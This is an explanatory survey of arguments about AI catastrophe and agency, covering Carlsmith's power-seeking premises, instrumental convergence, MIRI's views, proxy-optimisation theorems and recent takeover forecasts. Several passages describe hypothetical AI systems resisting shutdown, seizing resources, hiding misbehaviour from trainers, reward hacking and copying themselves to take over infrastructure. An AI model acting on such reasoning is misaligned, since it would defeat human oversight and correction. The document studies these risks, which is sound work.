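# Can highly capable AI cause a catastrophe without agency? The total-optimisation scenario and its critics

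## The question and its terms

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. Most writing about it concerns AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals through their own actions. People have long disagreed about whether the danger depends on agency, and the dispute persists partly because they use "agent", "power" and "catastrophe" differently.

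Suppose a company trains an AI system that outperforms the best human specialists in biology, programming and planning. One customer runs it as an autonomous agent with a budget, an internet connection and an instruction to expand the customer's business, and it decides for itself what to do next. An extremist group uses it as an adviser that answers questions about pathogens, and the members do everything else themselves. Several thousand firms use it as a routine tool for setting prices, screening loans and scheduling repairs to the power grid, and nobody at these firms wishes anyone harm. Which of these uses could lead to a catastrophe?

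A catastrophe is arguably possible in all three cases, but different things have to go wrong in each. The agent would have to pursue its instruction in ways its owner never wanted, without being stopped. The extremists would need advice good enough to overcome whatever has stopped similar groups before. With the firms, there may be no culprit, only a shared mistake that affects everyone at once or a slow loss of the ability to run things without the system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race to build AI with general human-level ability, treats these types of danger as independent. It follows that even if every leading developer achieved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), this would remove only the danger from the wayward agent, and an aligned adviser would still help the extremists.

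Some people find the adviser case reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, lists eight speakers on the optimistic side who see AI systems as tools without a will of their own and conclude that any danger to civilisation starts with human misuse. Even if they are right about who would be to blame, that doesn't settle how much damage a person could do with such a tool.

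### Capability, agency, optimisers and power

Capability is what a system can do on specified tasks, regardless of how it is used. Agency is choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal over many steps, adjusting when circumstances change. An optimiser is a process that searches among options for those that score highest on some objective. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual definition of power, which is roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money is one example.

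These properties often occur together in people, but they can occur separately, as a route planner shows. In a 2012 text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Holden Karnofsky describes how Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. This is optimisation, but if the user ignores the route, the program does nothing to make them follow it.

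A chess engine searches much harder and beats every human, yet it has no power beyond the board. Whether it is an agent depends on whom you ask. Karnofsky puts the chess program Rybka among the tools, while Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, as an "agentic planner", because it makes and executes plans using a model of the game. Both descriptions can be right. An engine that lists good moves for a student to study is a tool, and the same engine in a match picks every move itself and responds to whatever the opponent does. What such programs lack in either role is what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a model of the world broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. (Carlsmith's own example is AlphaGo, whose model ends at the edge of the Go board.)

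A nuclear weapon is enormously powerful, but it doesn't search for anything or adjust to anything. It gives power to whoever controls it. Carlsmith draws a related contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't trying" to spread. An agent that wanted to avoid the clean-up would be a different sort of problem.

A company, finally, has agency and often considerable power without any AI. It pursues profit for decades and adapts when the market changes, even if no single employee knows the whole plan. Carlsmith classes companies and nations as agent-like systems made up largely of human agents. AI can make such an institution more powerful while remaining only a tool within it. Capability amplification is this increase in what people or institutions can do because they have AI. The term does not refer here to the training method of the same name.

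A high score on a capability test is fairly weak evidence of a system's power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express a system's effective power as a function of its capabilities, its autonomy, the resources it can reach, the authority people have delegated to it and its coordination with other systems, in a given environment of institutions and controls. They don't specify the function, so it can't be used to calculate power. It is still useful as a checklist, because anyone who infers power from intelligence alone leaves out most of these factors.

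### Agency comes in degrees

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent, and several no longer try to draw a sharp line between agents and other systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the capacity to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to breaking vague objectives into new goals that the system generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They applied the scheme to four systems, all of which are now old.

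| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go program) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with software tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as a language model that can operate a computer. They differ most in the environment they act in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy by how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to human life. They distinguish between simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the AI affects the world only through people. A system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as the self-driving car. The extremists' adviser is in exactly that position, so a system that cannot act physically does not necessarily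 score low.

The grades also describe a deployment as much as a model. Giving the same model memory, tools or a few hundred million users changes its profile. This is why the opening case could keep the system fixed and vary only its use.

Agency also doesn't require a system to choose its own ultimate ends. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define functional agency by three conditions: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it cannot adapt. Humans rank highest, with language models and self-driving cars somewhere in between. These conditions concern how a system pursues a goal, and someone else can supply the goal itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would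 be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The extremists could likewise name a target and leave the steps to the AI, which could still be an agent.

None of these conditions involves consciousness. Miehling and colleagues characterise agency by function rather than inner experience. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) likewise find that the worry about power-seeking AI assumes neither consciousness nor humanlike desires, only great skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power. Malice is also unnecessary, because a badly specified objective can cause a catastrophe if it is pursued competently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control in which the AI need not intend the catastrophe, only be competent enough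 to make and execute the plans that lead to it.

People usually use "non-agentic AI" to mean a system built to answer, predict or explain, not to pursue goals in the world. But under Carlsmith's test, whether a system is an agentic planner depends on why it produces an output, not on the channel it uses. A system that can only answer questions is an agentic planner if it picks its answers to promote an objective, while a language model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt calls for one is not. The two might be hard to tell apart from the outside.

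### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe, as the word is used here, is harm on the scale of civilisation, whether or not humanity can recover. An existential catastrophe is one of three permanent endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki separate them with some care:

- Human extinction means that no member of the species is left alive. Even billions of deaths would fall short of it.
- Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries can still be recoverable.
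- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its own future, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might remain numerous and even prosperous.

The gap between a catastrophe and these endpoints is easy to lose in an argument, so it helps to write it down. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *E* the event that at least one of the endpoints comes about, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all of them once *C* has happened. Then, in Sienicki and Sienicki's accounting,

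P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of coming through one without a permanent loss is 95 per cent, the first term is half a per cent. Someone who shows that AI makes an engineered pandemic likely has raised P(*C*) but has not yet shown anything about *Q*. Human populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. The last term covers the case of the thousands of firms, where people could hand over control gradually, without a disaster.

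Carlsmith grants that systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice, contain and correct that harm before it became existential. An agent that resists correction would explain such a failure, and this is the strongest argument that agency matters. The argument seems right for accidents and many kinds of attack. It is less convincing for slow dependence, where there may be no single event to notice and the people who would have to correct the problem are profiting from it.

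"Disempowerment" is ambiguous because "power" has more than one sense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. A basketball coach has power over the team but disempowers nobody, since the players consent and benefit. Bales uses "domination" for cases where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disenfranchisement would be an existential catastrophe. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

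### Totalizing optimisation and its rivals

"Totalizing optimisation" is a label for a family of arguments. They all conclude with the total-optimisation scenario, a future in which one system, or several acting together, steers so much of the world towards its objective that humans no longer have a say. The arguments differ on how this would happen. In some versions, a single system improves itself very fast until nothing can oppose it. Carlsmith's version does not assume a sudden leap in capability, a single dominant system or an AI that maximises a mathematical function. An objection that defeats one version may therefore not apply to another.

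The dispute over agency took its present form in 2012, when Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best, but a tool then displays the result, while an agent carries it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied that the two would be much more alike internally than externally, and that passing plans through a human removes less of the danger than it seems to. In 2023 the blogger George Hosu argued that the quarrel over agency was unnecessary. Hosu thought the dispute was really about the limits of intelligence, and whether knowledge and fast thinking give a large advantage over the material world. If they do, there are already people who would use that advantage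 to kill, though Hosu doubted that they do. Karnofsky's side of the argument persists in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which attributes severe dangers, possibly including extinction, to the combination of agency and superhuman capability.

These exchanges have produced five positions, which differ in their answers to two questions. A person can hold more than one of these positions.

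| Position | Must the AI have agency? | How far does intelligence reach? |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful optimiser would take control of everything | Yes; the system itself pursues an objective and overcomes opposition | Far enough to defeat all human resistance |
| Intelligence cannot remove physical limits | It matters little, since agents and tools meet the same limits | Only as far as materials, energy, experiments and time allow |
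| People can supply the harmful goal | No; a willing human is enough | The danger stands or falls with this |
| AI without agency would be much safer | Yes, for the worst outcomes, so developers should leave it out | Perhaps very far, with people deciding what to do with the answers |
| No one need intend or steer the catastrophe | No, and no human villain either | A moderate reach is enough where use is wide and dependence deep |

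## The case that a powerful optimiser would take control of everything

People who expect the total-optimisation scenario usually reason in five steps. First, developers will build AI systems that make plans and understand the world. Second, the goals of those systems will differ from what people intended. Third, most goals are easier to reach with more power. Fourth, the systems will be able to take that power from humans. Fifth, humans will then be unable to get it back.

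The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the core of this case in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then split the idea into two theses, one about goals and one about means, and Carlsmith's 2021 report turned it into six premises with a probability for each. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), took the case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they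 build.

### Developers will build systems that plan

Carlsmith considers only systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning. The third is strategic awareness, which means that, unlike chess and Go programs, they understand what gaining power over people would lead to.

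The argument depends on all three properties. A system without advanced capability might seek power, but people could easily stop it. Without agentic planning, there is no objective for power to serve. Without strategic awareness, a planner can't represent the fact that more computers would help it reach its goal. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but the system doesn't hack into other computers or resist when engineers take it offline. Carlsmith doesn't claim that only systems with all three properties are dangerous, and grants in a footnote that other systems might seek power too.

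People would build such systems mostly because they would be useful. Running a company or a series of experiments involves choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world. Training one general planner may also be the cheapest way to automate many jobs, or planning may emerge in sophisticated systems even if nobody asked for it.

The main objection is that much valuable work, such as translation or classifying proteins, doesn't seem to need agentic planning. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task. But splitting the work among specialised programs doesn't necessarily remove the agency. One program could propose business plans, a second could forecast earnings, a third could check legality and a fourth could assign the tasks. No single program has the goal of making the company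 rich, but together they plan strategically towards it. People could stay involved as a check, though competition would push firms to remove them as the software gets faster.

MIRI's *The Problem* goes further and treats solving problems over a long time horizon as essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. Its example is Stockfish, a chess engine that changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. Equating the two seems too strong as a general claim, since a person can also get a long task done by giving a system many short ones. MIRI's claim about incentives, that the leading companies are explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented, is much safer.

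### Their goals will differ from ours

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

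Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. Carlsmith argues that if someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win.

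Still, the orthogonality thesis only claims that bad goals are possible. Whether they are likely depends on how developers train AI, and training can go wrong in two main ways. First, developers may reward something that merely correlates with what they want. In a simulated boat race, one AI earned its reward by hitting green blocks along the course, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn it. Carlsmith imagines a program that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program may have learned to find green arrows, and its developers won't be able to tell until the arrow is somewhere else. MIRI considers this second failure more fundamental, because developers "grow" modern AI systems through training and have no reliable way to give a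 system a chosen goal or to check that it has that goal.

As many people reply, an advanced AI would probably understand what its developers meant, but it could understand their wishes without sharing them. Carlsmith imagines agents that people train to obtain bananas in a world full of humans. The agents might learn exactly what humans mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever this earns bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

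A better objection is that a system's goals don't have to be perfect. It only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would do much to achieve this, and that testing would expose many of the remaining problems before release. But such training may teach concealment instead. If developers punish a model for lying, it might learn not to lie, or it might learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. MIRI expects concealment. Reasoning alone can't settle this, and the argument depends on experiments with real models more here than anywhere else.

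### Most goals favour gaining power

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the shortest version of this step. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play when it is off, so it should try to keep people from switching it off. The robot needs only a goal and the knowledge that being off would prevent it from reaching that goal. It doesn't need to fear death. Omohundro recalls audience members standing up, red in the face, to dispute the argument.

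Bostrom generalises the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. There are five on the list:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal.
- Keeping its present final goals, because an agent with different goals tomorrow will stop serving today's.
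- Better reasoning and more information, which lead to better decisions.
- Better technology, which gets more out of the same inputs.
- More resources, since matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not filing causes trouble for most of their other plans.

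OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of a system discovering that resources are useful. It is weak evidence about the real world, because nobody was discouraging the behaviour and the researchers may well have designed the room to see whether it would appear. Alexander Turner and colleagues have also formalised a similar argument.

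Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book, they add that it would want to stop humans from creating a second superintelligence, which might destroy the first or force it to share the universe's resources. Because the first doesn't control when humans might do this, it could have a reason to act before it is fully ready.

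One objection is that humans are intelligent, yet most don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort rarely pays, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, attribute the human appetite for power to our evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. But the argument here is that power is useful, which doesn't depend on how humans came to want it. The evolutionary objection would be a good reply to the claim that AI will seek power because humans do.

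The more serious difficulty is that useful things can take more effort to acquire than they are worth. Bostrom concedes that an agent may not find further expansion worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources or turn them into something it can use. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything, and Bostrom admits that the strategic reasoning in such cases is not well understood. His case for unlimited expansion concerns a superintelligence with no serious opposition and with self-replicating spacecraft. A single launch could then eventually claim a large part of the universe, so even a slight benefit would justify the effort. The thesis is much less informative about an AI system that has to buy its computing time and could lose everything if someone caught it cheating.

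### How a modest goal could lead to total control

The argument is meant to cover modest goals as well as grand ones. Suppose someone tells a very capable AI system to keep a cup on a table for a week. The system scores 1 if the cup stays there all week and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability of success.

If the system does nothing, that probability might be 99 per cent, because a cleaner could move the cup or a cat could knock it over. By locking the building and taking over the local power supply, the system could raise it to 99.9 per cent. The gain is only 0.9 percentage points, but the system chooses whichever action gives the higher probability. It doesn't count the electricity, the money or the people locked out of their offices. It would make the same choice if the plan destroyed a city, or if the gain were a thousand times smaller. The person who gave the instruction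 is also a risk, since they might change their mind and pick up the cup.

Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, then to check the checking, and so on. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected score. Soares uses a similar task, filling a cauldron, in a talk published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

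The example depends heavily on the words "nothing else counts". Suppose the designers penalise the system by one hundred-thousandth of the value of success for every dollar it spends. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent then justifies spending at most $900, and going from there to 99.99 per cent justifies only $90, so the system soon stops. But this penalty covers only money, and locking the cleaner in a cupboard costs almost none. The designers would have to penalise that as well, along with any other harmful action the system might find.

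Taking control also has to be safe for the system. If it tries to overpower everyone who might touch the cup and succeeds, the cup is 99.9 per cent safe. If it fails, people storm the room and the cup has an even chance of surviving. The attempt beats the 99 per cent available from doing nothing only if it has more than a 98 per cent chance of working. A system that is already likely to achieve its goal has little to gain from a fight and much to lose. So the cup example works for a system that can take control with almost no risk, but for weaker systems it arguably gives a reason not to try.

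Developers could try to give AI systems only goals that are limited in scope or time. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives would help, because a system with a deadline has less reason to deceive people or gather resources for a later benefit. But a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a week. People also have long-term aims and will want AI that pursues them, and training on long tasks may produce long-term goals even if nobody wants them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* accepts that some ways of defining goals would keep a system's behaviour very constrained, but doubts that such systems would be valuable. This prediction about the market could easily be wrong for some uses. For example, a laboratory might be happy with a system that designs one drug and stops.

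### The systems could win

MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is far easier than growing a larger brain. On this view, a superintelligence would easily win a contest with humanity.

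Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI to take control of everything. Many competing AI systems could also shut humans out, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. AI systems could gain power in mostly familiar ways, such as stealing or earning money, hacking into computers to run more copies of themselves, paying or persuading people, and taking over automated factories. Each of these has obstacles. Chip plants cost billions of dollars, and some science requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual humans would also face organisations of humans with their own AI.

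Even a serious loss of control might therefore remain partial. Carlsmith's threshold for a high-impact failure is $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one estimate, and humans remained in charge. After an AI disaster on that scale, governments might ban whole classes of system. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States and other countries away from nuclear power, perhaps more than was sensible.

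Proponents reply that the warnings could stop while the danger remains. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts humans would catch, so a period without warnings might mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that their models have become better at avoiding detection. Competing developers may also continue despite the warnings. Similarly, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions are still a problem. MIRI adds that some difficulties arise only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first real attempt.

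It is hard to say which of these forces would be stronger. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third matters because if weaker systems cause trouble for some years first, people will have had practice in dealing with them and will probably have better defences.

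### The result would be permanent

Unlike a human tyrant, who grows old and depends on soldiers who may desert, an AI system in control could copy itself. It would also have the same reasons to keep its power and its goals as it had to acquire power. If those goals were wrong, nobody would be able to correct them.

Carlsmith considers whether humans might keep some power by compromising with AI systems they can no longer remove, perhaps because destroying every copy would mean shutting down the internet. But systems with long-term goals would have reasons to go on gaining power, so the compromise might not last. Carlsmith also considers whether a world run by AI might turn out well, for instance because the systems were conscious and flourishing, but gives this little weight. He accepts that people might one day choose to share power with AI, but objects to their having no choice.

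Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond permanent disempowerment and predict extinction. For that to happen, the systems would also need a reason to kill people, or would have to destroy the conditions people need to live. Bostrom suggests that humans could threaten an AI's plans and are certainly made of matter it could use. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but extinction is more controversial among them. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares write, but argues that the book proves a fair bit less than it states. It counts three of the book's premises as explicit and defended at length, and two equally important ones as only implicit.

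### Carlsmith's probabilities

In April 2021 Carlsmith put a number on each premise, on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
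| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's figures are personal judgements, and he warns against relying on them. With low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. Multiplying many premises can also make the total artificially low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got roughly 5 per cent. He treats the product as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen without every premise holding.

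MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two estimates are far apart, although they have different conditions and describe different outcomes. To get 90 per cent from six premises, each would need a probability of about 98 per cent on average. MIRI's researchers would probably reject splitting the argument into six premises, since they think many different paths lead to extinction. Even so, anyone who shares their confidence has to regard nearly every objection above as almost certainly wrong.

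### Who holds the view now

Paul Christiano is a notable recent convert to short timelines. He helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people could make it safe.

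In November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover doesn't require deaths.

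Part of his reason is that nobody yet has a reliable way to align a superintelligence. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that better grading and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted) should help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

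He expects the decisive failure to come during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. He told Patel that the current path has perhaps a one-in-three chance of leading to superintelligence within a year, and put the risk of takeover in that year at around 10 per cent. Slowing down at that stage would be painful, because the leading laboratories' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems or the methods behind them. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) finds this assessment persuasive and summarises how a takeover might happen. A swarm of AI agents would gain control of the company that made it and copy itself outside the company. Billions of copies would then take over the internet's infrastructure before overthrowing the US government.

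Christiano's dates therefore depend on AI soon greatly speeding up its own development, which Carlsmith deliberately avoided assuming. Someone who doubts this will happen has good reason to reject the three-year forecast, but would still have to answer the slower version of the argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Christiano says the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

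## When optimisation goes to extremes, and when it does not

The system guarding the cup went to extremes because its score depended only on the cup. Real objectives also leave things out, usually because nobody thought of them or knew how to measure them. Whether these omissions matter depends on what people value, how hard the system optimises and how much of the world it can change.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

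*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. For a content recommendation system, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent people from having as much as they like of everything. A designer gives a machine a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

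The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the process has settled with some omitted attribute still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Suppose people value two things, *a* and *b*, and the true value of a situation is *a* × *b*. The budget is 10, so *a* + *b* can't exceed 10, and neither *a* nor *b* can fall below zero. The proxy counts only *a*. The world starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, with four units of the budget unused.

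| | *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Budget fully spent | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Two units moved from *b* to *a* | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Four units moved | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the machine only spends spare resources, and true value rises fivefold. After that, it has to take every extra unit of *a* from *b*. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would think things were steadily improving, even though the final result is worthless. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that more of the same optimisation will help.

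Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the machine as a black box, and their result holds for any method of raising the proxy. The machine doesn't have to be an agent, have a model of human beings or have any interest in its own survival. A company that tries two page layouts every week and keeps whichever earns more could produce the same outcome.

An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. If a law keeps *b* at 4 or above, the process stops at (6, 4), where true value is 24. And if people valued *a* + *b* instead of *a* × *b*, moving units from one to the other wouldn't change true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. First, for every level of value, the set of possible situations at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means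 that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a situation that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The first condition seems plausible for much of what people care about, since no amount of entertainment makes up for having no air. The second depends partly on the machine, which in the model controls the entire budget. If it could move only two units of the budget after reaching (5, 5), it would stop at (7, 3), and people would lose 4 of their 25 units of value.

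One remedy is to prevent the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. With *b* fixed at 5, the machine stops at (5, 5), the best possible point. But designers would have to protect a large number of attributes, including ones they hadn't thought of. The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if people always choose the attributes that matter most at the time, the machine doesn't waste resources, and the world changes slowly enough for people to react.

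People must also remain able to revise the proxy, and agency affects whether they can. The company's layout test cannot work out that its managers might cancel it, but an agent that understood this could have a reason to stop them.

### Why not write a complete objective?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They argue that for a sufficiently capable system, a safe objective of this kind would require an impractical amount of information.

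Marklund and colleagues begin their argument by comparing two robots. One has an untrained neural network and falls over. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The second robot is catastrophic rather than useless because it is competent. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

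To stay above the threshold, under their assumptions, the designer must convey at least

information ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for a contingency plan. Most of the safe outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe roughly 1/*p* of them.

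Suppose, for example, that *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits, and the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical digital photograph contains. The bound becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a million, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

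The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still treat the groups as independent. People, however, generalise when they learn values. Someone who knows that it is wrong to poison a river doesn't need separate instructions about lakes. If AI systems generalise even moderately well, the real requirement could be far smaller than the theorem implies.

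### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Neither result says that a system will seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, were the first to develop a formal theory of when the best course of action tends to involve gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player has a choice:

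- Go left, meet a ghost and die.
- Go right, survive and choose again:
  - eat a cherry
  - eat an apple

If we set aside the game's usual scoring, an agent could assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in six ways.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
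| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six orders favour staying alive, because two of the three endings require it. If there were 99 endings on the right and one on the left, 99 per cent of the orders would favour going right. In these theorems, "most goals" means most of the assignments you get by taking any set of values and shuffling which outcome gets which value. The count does not show how often such goals would arise in practice.

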